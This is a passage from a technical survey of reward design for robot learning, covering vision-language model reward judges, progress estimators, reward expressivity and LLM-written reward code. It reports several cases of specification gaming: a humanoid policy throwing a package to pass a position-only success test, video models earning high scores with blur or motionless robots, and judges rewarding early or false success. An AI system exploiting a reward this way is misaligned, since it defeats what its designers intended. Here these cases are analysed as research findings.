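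Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to high-dimensional observations such as pixels, which they consider better suited to neural networks. Language to Rewards and IKER already use a network to find the objects and a program to compute the reward from their positions. On a phone, the operating system supplies this kind of information without a network for any app that describes its screen fully. An app that draws its own graphics, as many games do, may expose little more than a blank rectangle, in which case the designer has to extract the information from the image.

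## Training where no simulator state exists

Reward code can read simulator state only when the policy trains in a simulator. A program has no exact object poses to read when a robot practises on a real table, when a policy learns from old recordings that don't include those poses, or when a policy practises inside a network that generates video. In these cases, the reward has to come from whatever the sensors or the network provide.

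### Scoring recordings of a dressing robot

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded attempts, without making new ones. It suits tasks where failed attempts are slow or risky, such as putting clothes on a person. The algorithm still needs a reward for every recorded step.

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 485 recordings of a robot pulling a sleeve up people's arms. The recordings come from an earlier study of a policy trained in simulation and then moved to the real robot. The simulation didn't match reality exactly, so the policy fails in some of the recordings.

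The researchers give two reasons why they had no usable state. Cloth has no known compact description, and even if someone chose a few key points on the garment, software could not locate them reliably from sensor data. They instead had a cloud of points from a depth camera, covering the garment and the arm, plus one point for the gripper. None of these points is labelled "cuff" or "elbow", so a reward program would have little to refer to.

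The dressing study used the comparison method from RL-VLM-F with one change. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of ordinary camera images and chose the image in each pair that showed the dressing further along. The reward network learned from these labels, but its input was the three-dimensional point clouds recorded at the same moments instead of the images. The network then scored all 26,158 recorded steps, and an offline algorithm trained a dressing policy on the scored steps. The policy also takes point clouds as input.

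The researchers tested the policy on a manikin and on a second robot arm held out like a human forearm, neither of which appeared in the recordings. They made five attempts with each of three garments and measured the fraction of the arm's length that the sleeve covered. On the manikin, the new policy and a policy that only imitated the recordings both averaged about 0.9. On the robot arm, the new policy averaged 0.83 and the imitation policy 0.32. The imitation policy kept moving straight ahead instead of following the forearm, and the garment got stuck.

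This is good evidence that a reward from image comparisons can extract a useful policy from flawed real recordings. The real test included no other reward, so it does not show that this one beats the alternatives. It also did not include the simulator-trained policy that had produced the recordings.

Simulated tasks allow a closer comparison because the true reward is available. The table shows success rates for opening a drawer, using recordings of three quality levels. The policies took simulator state as input regardless of which reward they learned from.

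| Reward added to the recordings | Random actions | Half-trained policy | Expert policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, from simulator state | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Image preferences | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The same average reward at every step | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The reward hardly matters when a robot trains on expert recordings, because even a constant reward works. When it trains on random recordings, only the reward separates useful actions from useless ones. In that case, rewards from image preferences worked nearly as well as the true reward, while the robot learned nothing from CLIP rewards.

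The method tolerates random labeling errors better than errors concentrated on similar states. When Venkataraman and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random, the policy trained on random drawer data still succeeded 99% of the time. When they concentrated the errors on pairs of similar states, success fell to zero. Vision-language models tend to make the second kind of error, so for the dressing task the researchers compared only images taken some time apart. Even so, from some camera angles, GPT-4o missed that the robot was holding the garment and judged that the person was already dressed.

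### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

The dressing reward works for only one task. A robot that learns many tasks would be easier to train with a single model that can score videos of all of them. Such a model needs examples of failure, but most public robot recordings are demonstrations by skilled operators. A model trained only on those could learn to give every video the maximum score.

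Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures out of successes. They started with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on real robots, and took at most 1,200 recordings from each of its datasets. Every demonstration got the top score of 5. They then created lower-scoring examples in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a complete failure if the instruction was "clean the pot on the stove", and a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that would deserve scores from 1 to 4. A smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the results.
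- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the recording stops before the robot has finished.

The scores describe the scene at the end of the video. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and a 4 means one minor requirement is missing. The researchers also added RoboArena, a set of recordings of real robot successes and failures, scored by human evaluators. They used the combined 45,072 examples to fine-tune two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

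The artificial failures reduced the smaller model's average error on the test set from 1.45 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale. Leaving out only the shortened videos gave an error of 1.08.

For the test set, a person checked each label against the video and discarded examples with wrong labels, which left 2,831 examples. Lee and colleagues ranked 22 models on this set, including their own two. The table gives the average error for some of them.

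| Model | All recordings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may be inflated, because it helped create and check many of the labels, and the human checkers saw its reasoning while they worked. People assigned the RoboArena scores, so that column is probably fairer. RoboReward 8B still leads there, but its margin over its base model is smaller. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

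Accuracy varied a lot between datasets. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.10 points on a set of pick-and-place recordings and by 1.39 on recordings of two arms reaching for and unfolding a towel. Each of the 13 highest-ranked models was off by more than a point on the towel recordings. Cloth is the standard example of a material that reward code can't describe, but these results suggest that general video scorers don't handle it well either.

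### What an inaccurate reward does to a real robot

Lee and colleagues first studied the effect of reward accuracy in simulation, where they could compare each learned reward with the true one. They trained vision-language models to give either a yes-or-no verdict or a progress score. Policies learned almost as fast from the progress scores as from the true success signal, but much more slowly from the yes-or-no verdicts. One likely reason is that a wrong verdict can give a failure the full reward, as a distance threshold does when it counts a failure as a success. Across reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the final success rate was 0.83.

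They then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks that were new to it. Starting from a policy trained on demonstrations, the arm practised for 6,000 steps. It received one reward at the end of each attempt, from a person or from a model that had watched the video. The table shows success over 20 test attempts.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
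| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The model that did better on the test set also trained the robot better, although two models are too few to establish a pattern. A seemingly small difference in average error, 0.91 instead of 0.67, came with a large difference in training on the monkey task, where the robot learned almost nothing with the less accurate model.

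Some of Gemini Robotics-ER's mistakes suggest why. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped to one side and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks while the monkey was still hanging in the gripper above the towel. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed drawer attempt, it identified the objects correctly but wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled, which is what usually happens.

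Mistakes like these can multiply during learning. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model to detect success. The model signalled success too early, so the reward rose during training even though the arm never completed the task.

Their remedy leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A person supplies a few demonstrations and marks where success occurs. A second model proposes new wordings, and the search keeps the wording that maximises

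(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

A false success therefore counts a hundred times as much as a missed one. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the search can get stuck on it. To avoid this, Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times from different starting points. They report better learning on simulated tasks and used the method to train a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot.

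### Robometer and TOPReward

RoboReward grades a whole attempt on a fixed scale. Robometer, also from 2026, learns partly from comparisons between attempts. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Robometer as a single model that estimates progress, detects success and chooses the better of two recordings. Comparisons are useful for imperfect attempts because it is easier to judge which of two failures got further than to give each an exact score.

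TOPReward involves no reward training at all. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, noticed that open vision-language models do badly when asked to write down a percentage of progress. They suspected that the models followed the video well enough but were bad at producing numbers. Their prompt therefore states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next word:

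rₜ = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, so the model doesn't have to write a number. If the probability rises from 1% to 20% as the robot works, the reward rises from −4.6 to −1.6.

Chen and colleagues tested whether scores rise over the course of successful recordings, using a correlation that equals 1 when the scores always rise. On their own set of 113 real tasks, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B reached 0.94 and Robometer reached 0.86. But later frames in a successful recording are nearly always closer to the goal, so a score that tracked only elapsed time would reach 1 on this test.

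Other tests are harder to pass just by tracking elapsed time. When the researchers paired videos with instructions from other tasks, TOPReward's average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a typical probability of about 19% to less than 1%. In a mix of 150 successful attempts and 129 failures, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time with the same 8-billion-parameter model and 97% with a larger one, compared with 93% for Robometer.

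On a real robot, Chen and colleagues used the scores to weight human demonstrations, so that the policy imitated steps more closely when their scores were rising. This beat ordinary imitation on all six tasks, by 0.7 to 3 points out of 10. Wrong scores do less harm here than in reinforcement learning, because the weights are always positive and never exceed 2, so an error can only make the robot copy a human action a little too much or too little.

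The approach depends heavily on the prompt format. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires a chat format, the correlation on Open X-Embodiment recordings was 0.43, about half that of the much smaller Qwen model. Chen and colleagues also expect noisy scores for small objects and precise alignment, where the model can't distinguish one stage from the next.

### Mistakes and recoveries

The easiest way to label progress is by time, because no person has to score the frames. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took frames from demonstrations in 24 datasets and labelled each by its position in the recording, so a frame 30% of the way through counts as 30% progress. However, the labels keep rising steadily even when a robot drops a cup halfway through and picks it up again.

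These labels are also hard to predict. After training, Wu and colleagues' model picked the right tenth of the recording for 13.9% of frames, up from 13.1%, and came within two tenths for 51%, up from 42%. Such rough estimates are evidently still enough to help a policy that already partly works. The model's rewards improved policies in simulation, where they narrowed the gap to rewards computed from exact state, and weighting demonstrations by its scores helped on four real tasks.

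RoboReward creates failure examples by changing instructions and cutting videos short, so the examples contain no accidents. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) staged accidents in a simulator. They moved the gripper's target so that the gripper closed on air, turned off collision avoidance so that the arm hit something, or twisted the grip in mid-air until the object fell. They used the simulator's state to score progress throughout each attempt. The score rises until the accident, falls afterwards, and rises again if the robot recovers. They then trained a vision-language model to predict the score from camera images.

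On its own test set, DenseReward had an average error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for RoboReward 8B and 0.37 for Robometer. The comparison favours DenseReward because the test uses its rules for how far a score should fall after an accident, and because RoboReward learned to grade finished attempts, not single moments. On real recordings, DenseReward's error was 0.26. Recoveries are also rare in its training data, with 255 examples among the 12,481 recordings from the main simulator.

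Fang and colleagues trained a real robot arm with the score added to the usual reward for finishing the task. Success rose from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each task had ten test attempts, so these are differences of two and three successes.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a dataset and benchmark focused on real mistakes. It has 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, and people marked the frames in which the robot grasped at nothing or dropped an object. All the recordings end in success, so every marked mistake is followed by a recovery. Wang and colleagues tested two progress estimators trained on these tasks, the earlier SARM and their own REMORA, but not the general models.

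On the bottle task, SARM's estimates were off by an average of 3.5 percentage points and REMORA's by 3.3. But mistakes take up only about 22,000 of the task's 900,000 frames, so an estimator could miss most of them and still have a low average error. SARM was slightly better at putting the frames in the right order, though in an example that the researchers plot, REMORA follows the setback and recovery more closely.

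REMORA's network gives a probability to every level of progress. When a scene could belong to either of two stages, the probabilities form two peaks. An estimate based on the middle value of the whole distribution can then jump back and forth as the balance shifts, so REMORA's last step chooses the peak nearest to its previous estimate. In a test that used the middle value instead and changed nothing else, the average error on the bottle task rose from 3.3 to 6.0 points. The two methods were about equal on the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake.

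Only 26 test recordings across the two tasks include a mistake, and no robot learned from these estimates, so it is uncertain how much a policy would benefit from better tracking of setbacks. Zhang and colleagues note that many models in the field use a few widely spaced frames and can miss a slight slip or an unstable grasp, and that the large models are too slow to run at every control step.

### Rewards inside a video model

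A learned world model can take the place of both the robot and the physics simulator. *WorldArena 2.0* writes one step of training inside such a model as

aₜ ~ π(hₜ),  oₜ₊₁ ~ P(hₜ, aₜ),  rₜ = R(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ is the history so far, including the instruction, π is the policy, P is the video model and R is the reward model. The next observation oₜ₊₁ is a generated image, and it is the reward model's only evidence of what the action did.

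RoboTwin 2.0, the physics simulator used for the final evaluation, has an exact test of success, but the test uses stored object positions, which generated frames don't have. Running the simulator alongside the video model wouldn't help, because the two scenes would drift apart after a few actions, and the test would check the simulated cube while the policy responded to the generated one. If the simulator were accurate and fast enough to prevent this, there would be little reason to train in the video model.

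*WorldArena 2.0* therefore uses the success test only at the end. The researchers adapt the video model and the reward model to recordings from the simulator, then freeze both. The policy makes groups of attempts inside the video model, and training reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average. Researchers can swap in a different reward model without changing the rest. *WorldArena 2.0* reports gains in the simulator from this training, but severe gaps in sustained contact and in transfer to physical robots.

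Realistic output does not guarantee a useful model. In a separate test, they extended several video models to predict the readings of touch sensors and used the predictions to control a simulated robot. One model's predicted touch images matched the real ones better than another's, with a similarity of 0.46 against 0.28. But the robot failed every attempt to plug in an HDMI cable with the first model, and succeeded in 70% of attempts with the second.

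A generated video can also get a high score from a reward model without showing the task being done. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video models with two general-purpose video scorers and found that bad videos got high scores in four ways. Blur or shadows hid the faults, the robot barely moved, the background became so plain that little could go wrong, or objects broke physical laws while the scene still seemed to match the instruction.

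Their proposed remedy spends more effort on checking each video:

1. A vision-language model describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so that it is less likely to report what was supposed to happen.
2. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of required actions, objects and outcomes.
3. It compares the description with the list and grades the task, the physics and the picture quality.
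4. It re-examines doubtful points by enlarging parts of frames and following the motion of tracked points, and checks for requirements that it missed or made up.
5. Fixed rules convert the grades into a reward.

With T for the task, P for the physics and V for the picture, the basic reward is

R = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

A video that shows a completed task (T = 1) with minor physical defects (P = 0.75) and a clear picture (V = 1) gets a reward of 0.83. A visually and physically perfect video in which the robot fails (T = 0) would still get 0.30, enough to encourage a video model to generate robots that stand still. Another rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows failure or if an essential part of the task isn't visible.

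Li and colleagues report better benchmark results for three open video models, and fewer undeserved rewards for failures and for clips that hide the outcome. They refined the system over 16 versions on the same 180 videos, and acknowledge that results on those videos don't measure how well it handles new ones. The method trains the video model itself, so the results don't establish whether it would help a robot's policy. The final judgement also still comes from images, where tracked points that move together can suggest that a gripper is holding a cube but can't prove contact.

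### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

Supporters of reward code also argue that if a real scene has no simulator state, an engineer can build a simulated copy that does, train the policy there with exact variables, and transfer it back to the real scene. IKER, which moved shoes and books by their keypoints, works this way.

Robots can also practice far more in simulation. The WidowX arm had 6,000 real steps and needed a policy that already worked occasionally, while Text2Touch used 8 billion simulated steps to train each of its final policies. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as DrEureka's robot on the yoga ball showed.

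This answer is weaker for the dressing task. The policy that produced the recordings was trained in simulation and still failed on some real arms. An engineer could try to model the garments better, but every jacket and arm would differ from the simulation in new ways. Venkataraman and colleagues instead used the imperfect policy as a source of data. Their approach suggests a practical sequence of training a policy as far as the simulator allows, running it on the real robot, and improving it from the recordings with an image-based reward.

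For rigid objects that a robot will handle repeatedly, rebuilding the scene in simulation is usually the better choice. Sometimes one extra sensor is enough, without a simulation or a video model. Zhang and colleagues consider rewards computed from state practical in "simulation or instrumented environments", and a drawer is easy to instrument. A cheap distance sensor would have caught both of Gemini Robotics-ER's drawer mistakes.

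Image-based rewards make more sense for handling clothing, and for robots given a changing set of short tasks in places nobody has modelled. They work best when the robot starts with some skill and the model has to judge only the end of each attempt. Training inside a video model is harder to recommend on its own. It can add practice when real attempts are scarce, but the result still has to be confirmed in a simulator or on a physical robot.

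Long tasks remain difficult with either approach. Lee and colleagues limit RoboReward to short tasks and leave multi-stage tasks to future work, and IKER also performed poorly on its longest task.

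## Which goals each kind of reward can express

The input a reward needs depends on the goal as well as on where training takes place. A reward function usually receives some features of a state, such as a list of variables or a camera image. It can express a goal only if any two states with the same features should get the same reward.

Let f(s) be the features of state s, and R*(s) the reward that the designer would ideally give. Any reward computed from the features has the form R(s) = h(f(s)). Some function h reproduces the ideal reward exactly when, for every pair of states,

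f(s₁) = f(s₂) implies R*(s₁) = R*(s₂)

If two states have the same features but should get different rewards, h gives both the same reward, which is wrong for at least one of them. If no such pair exists, h can be defined to give every state the correct reward.

A reward program can still train the right behaviour when its input leaves out some differences that matter to the goal. The right behaviour only has to earn the most total reward, and two states that look alike to the program cause trouble only if the robot can reach both. For example, a program that ignores colour can still reward picking up a red cube if it is the only cube on the table.

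Suppose the table holds a red cube and a blue one, and the program receives their positions as "cube 1" and "cube 2", in random order and without colours. If the cubes swap places, the program may receive the same numbers, so no formula based on them can reward picking up only the red one. Klissarov and colleagues point out that reward code requires a symbolic representation of the environment. Under the condition above, the representation in this example needs one more variable, for colour.

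For a reward computed from a single image, the features are the picture ψ(s). The picture includes colours without anyone having to list them. But a gripper squeezing a steel block with 5 newtons of force looks the same as one squeezing it with 50, so no image model can reward the gentler grip over the firmer one.

In a simulator, a program with access to the whole state, including the camera, lights and textures, could compute any image reward, if necessary by rendering the image and running CLIP on it. It could also reward goals that depend on forces or hidden objects, which the image doesn't show. In practice, though, reward code reads only the variables that somebody has exposed, and these may leave out things that any camera would show.

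### Writing a goal down and recognising it

A goal is representable if the features differ between states that deserve different rewards. For reward code, the goal must also be writable, meaning that a person or a language model can program that distinction. For an image reward, the goal must be representable and recognisable, meaning that the scoring model gives higher scores to images of states that deserve higher rewards.

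The joint angles of a simulated humanoid determine whether it is in the lotus position, but reward code for the pose would have to specify how far each hip turns outwards, how far each knee bends and where each foot rests on the opposite thigh, with a tolerance for each. Naming the pose is much easier, and Rocamonde and colleagues taught it using a CLIP reward specified by one sentence. An image can show crossed arms just as well, but their humanoid never learned to cross its arms, probably because CLIP could not recognise the pose.

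Language models may be able to write rewards for goals that people would struggle to express as code. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) mentions a humanoid backflip as something most people recognise but find difficult to express in numbers. GPT-4 had already written reward code that taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, and Xie and colleagues judged all 100 of the robot's test attempts successful. That robot moves in only two dimensions, so its flip can be described mostly by one angle, and a humanoid's flip would be harder to specify.

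### Six goals compared

The table compares reward code that reads the simulator's current state with a model that scores one still image.

| Goal | Code reading the current state | Model scoring one image | Needs history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep grip force under a limit | Easy if the simulator exposes contact force | Impossible for rigid objects | No |
| Open a drawer 20 cm | Easy | Possible, but imprecise | No |
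| Fold a cloth diagonally | Possible once someone has identified the corners | Possible if the fold is in view | No |
| Sit in a lotus position | Possible, but awkward to write | Easy for a large enough CLIP model | No |
| Walk gracefully | Only through substitutes such as smoothness | Impossible | Yes |
| Stir for thirty seconds | Impossible without a timer | Impossible without a visible timer | Yes |

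A reward program that reads the simulator state can compare the grip force with a limit at every step and subtract a penalty if the force is too high. Camera images might show a soft tomato deforming under too much pressure, but a simulator that treats objects as rigid would render the same picture at any force.

A reward that reads simulator state can express the goal "open the drawer 20 centimetres" with one comparison, such as whether the drawer's position is within 1 centimetre of 0.20 metres. A camera image contains this information only coarsely. If a picture 128 pixels wide covers one metre, a centimetre takes up about 1.3 pixels. Captions also rarely mention how far a drawer is open, so training probably put little pressure on CLIP to distinguish 15 centimetres from 20. An image reward is better suited to the less precise goal "open the drawer".

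A reward program that reads simulator state can be short for folding a square cloth diagonally, even though cloth is a standard example in arguments for images. The program checks that one pair of opposite corners meets and that every other distance between corners is the same as when the cloth lay flat. A shirt has sleeves and a collar, and its owner may accept several ways of folding it, so a list of distances would be much longer and would probably miss something. An image reward can use the same kind of sentence to describe either goal.

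The image reward has its clearest advantage with the lotus position, which is easy to name, visible in a single camera view and tedious to define in joint angles. Small errors in the pose are also acceptable. If the task required the left knee to bend by exactly 130 degrees, reward code would be the better choice.

Yu and colleagues cite "walk gracefully" as a task that is hard to describe in language, and suggest that a video of the desired behaviour could help. Simulator state includes velocities, so a program can penalise a swaying torso or a foot that hits the ground hard. But grace also depends on whether one step matches the next, which the state at a single moment can't show. A still image provides even less information, because a graceful walker and a stumbling one can pass through the same pose.

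When a robot stirs soup, a program can detect from the spoon's velocity that it is moving around the pot. But the spoon, pot and soup may be in the same state after 10 seconds, when the robot should continue, as they are after 40 seconds, when it should stop.

### Goals that need history

No reward computed from one moment at a time can express the last two goals, whether its input is pixels or exact state. In the stirring task, even the complete physical state does not meet the condition for expressing a goal, because identical states can require different rewards depending on what happened earlier.

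The remedy is to store what happened earlier. Let T_t be the number of seconds the robot has spent stirring by step t. The reward could then be

R_t = |T_{t−1} − 30| − |T_t − 30|

The robot earns 1 point for each second of stirring up to the thirtieth and loses 1 point for each second after that. Without discounting, it earns 20 points for stirring for 20 seconds, 30 points for 30 seconds, and 20 points for 40 seconds. Without the timer, a program could reward each moment of stirring, but the robot would learn to stir for as long as possible.

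A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define the designer's task separately from the reward, in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

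One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the robot's two coordinates. On any square, moving left is correct for a robot that has been moving left and wrong for one that has been moving up, but the coordinates are the same in both cases. No Markov reward can therefore make the four acceptable policies better than all the others. If the state also includes the previous move, a reward of 1 each time the robot repeats that move expresses the task.

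Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or determines that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a reward can express tasks in three further classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the designer cares about risk. These results assume that the reward can use the full state, so better perception would not remove the limits.

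Reward code can get history from a few extra variables. The programs in the Gran Turismo project receive both the current and the previous observation, so they can detect when one car has just overtaken another. Image rewards can compare the current frame with an earlier one, as VLM-AR3L does, or use a model that takes video. Rocamonde and colleagues limited their experiments to goals that a single image can show, and expected video models to extend the method to other goals. A video model still needs enough frames, since one frame every ten seconds would show little about how someone walks.

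### When the variable is missing

If a goal depends on something the program can't read, a language model may invent a variable for it. For a gentle-gripping task, it might write `gripper.contact_force` when the simulator has no such field. The program then crashes, which at least makes the problem visible. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) reports that generated code occasionally contains undefined variables and mismatched types. Its method quickly tests each program before training to catch these errors.

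An invented variable name can be useful. In *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024), the model may make up variables when the available ones are insufficient, and then prompts the user to supply them. This shows the user what information the goal requires before training starts.

A long list of variables causes a different naming problem, in which the right variable exists but the model gets its name or type wrong. This happened often in Text2Touch, which has more than 70 variables. Field and colleagues tested their two remedies separately and together: the header that lists every variable, and the adjustable bonus and penalty.

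The header alone did not help any of the five models solve the task. With only the adjustable bonus and penalty, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash also had a solve rate of 0%, but adding the header raised their rates to 84%, 28% and 31%. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 10% and 16% with or without the header. Even in the set-ups that produced each model's best rewards, only 45% to 93% of programs ran, depending on the model. A program needs correct names, but they don't guarantee a good reward.

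The model can also substitute a proxy, an available variable that usually changes along with the missing one. This is more dangerous than an invented name because the program runs without an error. People use proxies too, as in Eureka's pouring task, where the human-written success test ignored the water. Automatic repair can turn an invented name into a proxy. When a language model receives an error message saying that `contact_force` doesn't exist, the easiest correction is to use the distance between the fingers.

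Sometimes the variable is available but the instruction doesn't mention it. Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, without specifying which way up. A person who watched a video of the result noticed the missing requirement and explained how the torso should face, and GPT-4 revised the program. "Open the cabinet" also doesn't specify whether the robot should pull the handle or the edge of the door, which could damage the furniture. An image reward based on the same sentence would be equally ambiguous.

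### RDA: checking the behaviour as well as the result

Lee and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model can do this checking. Their Reward Design Agent (RDA) writes reward code over simulator state and revises it after examining images of the trained policy. They compared it with Eureka on 12 ManiSkill tasks and four tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of training.

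Success in the table is measured by each simulator's own test. For alignment with the instruction, GPT-4.1 rated five videos per policy, four times each. The alignment score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
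| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Some tasks had large gaps between success and alignment that don't show in the averages. Eureka's policy for lifting a peg upright always succeeded, but its alignment score was only 0.46. In a HumanoidBench task, the instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policy delivered the package 95% of the time but scored 0.29 for alignment, because the robot threw the package instead of pushing it. Throwing still counted as success because the test checked only where the package ended up. Most of Eureka's ManiSkill policies did follow their instructions, so this evidence of misalignment comes from a few tasks.

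The problem with the package was not a missing position. The simulator exposed the positions of the hands and the box, and a program could have used them to require the robot to stay behind it. Eureka's written report contained only numbers about the reward, which did not reveal that the robot was throwing the box. RDA adds images at this point in the search:

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, each with a component for every subtask.
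2. The system trains a policy with each program and records three attempts.
3. GPT-5 examines frames from each attempt together with the values of the reward components. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains what went wrong.
4. The system keeps the program with the highest average score from this visual analysis.
5. GPT-5 clarifies a subtask if necessary, then writes new versions of the program that address the faults it found.

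The search lasts five rounds. In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed it that way. GPT-5 noticed that the hands were barely involved, and rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. The main changes to the reward program were, in shortened form:

```
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward    = forward * both_hands
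progress   = progress * both_hands
```

The robot now earns little for moving the box unless both contact scores are high. Over the search, alignment on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the robot had delivered the box reliably since the early rounds.

The contact scores are themselves proxies, which the revised program estimates from hand positions instead of reading a force. RDA's prompts forbid the model from assuming variables that the environment's code does not define. Each score is close to exp(−5d) for a hand behind the box, where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face. Two hands hovering 10 centimetres behind that centre get about 0.60 each, while two hands flat on the box, 20 centimetres to either side of the centre, get only about 0.36 each. The revision still improved the behaviour, even though it scores closeness to that centre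 rather than the contact the instruction asks for.

To find out which part of RDA mattered most, Lee and colleagues added its parts to Eureka one at a time and tested them on the package task and plugging in a charger. When they allowed training to continue from the best earlier policy, Eureka averaged 0.35 for alignment and 0.55 for success. Adding the visual analysis raised these to 0.82 and 0.83. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but hardly changed alignment.

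The judge's mistakes make the alignment scores less reliable. On the basketball task, RDA received a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but had a success rate of zero. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from learning to throw it at the basket, so GPT-4.1 was probably giving perfect scores to attempts that never put the ball in the basket. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias, but two models from the same company may still miss the same things.

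### Gran Turismo: choosing programs by comparing races

Good sportsmanship in a car race is harder to define than successful delivery of a package. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Eureka, wanted a program to play the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They had no fitness function for the search, so their system has a vision-language model compare the trained driving agents.

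GPT-4o receives the names, types and descriptions of the game's state variables, but not the code that runs the game. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that naming and describing the variables properly took some effort. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward programs and the system trains drivers with five of them. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of drivers, using video at ten frames per second and the matching state data. It describes the videos in 15-second clips to keep them manageable, and a language model chooses the better driver from the descriptions. The Bradley-Terry formula, which RL-VLM-F also uses, turns the ten comparisons into a ranking. A person comments on the winner, and GPT-4o revises the winner's reward program.

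Ma and colleagues compared their system with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with a reward that experts had refined over time. They ran each version of their system ten times and counted a final driver as valid if it spent no more time colliding with other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers.

| Version | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
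| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One program per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with a model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Choosing among several programs helped somewhat, but the human comments did more to make the drivers obey the rules. Ma and colleagues also used the system for two unusual goals, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that one run was enough for each.

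No variable in the game measures sportsmanship, so the reward programs approximated it. All 200 programs that Ma and colleagues analysed discouraged collisions and leaving the track, and 59% rewarded overtaking without contact. The final test also measured collisions and time off the track. A driver could hold up other cars unfairly without touching them and still pass the test. A judge that watches the race could mark the driver down for this, even though the test's variables would not reveal it.

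Ma and colleagues checked the judge by asking ten people who knew the game to compare some of the same pairs of drivers from video. The table shows how often each source's choices matched the human choices. Guessing would match them about half the time.

| Source of the choice | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 79% |
| Vision-language model, video and state data | 74% |
| Vision-language model, state data only | 71% |
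| Vision-language model, video only | 63% |

State data helped the judge more than video did, even though the people had used only video, and using both gave the best results. This suggests another way to combine the two inputs. The reward code can read state at every training step, which takes little compute, while the vision-language model, which takes more, examines only a few finished drivers or attempts.

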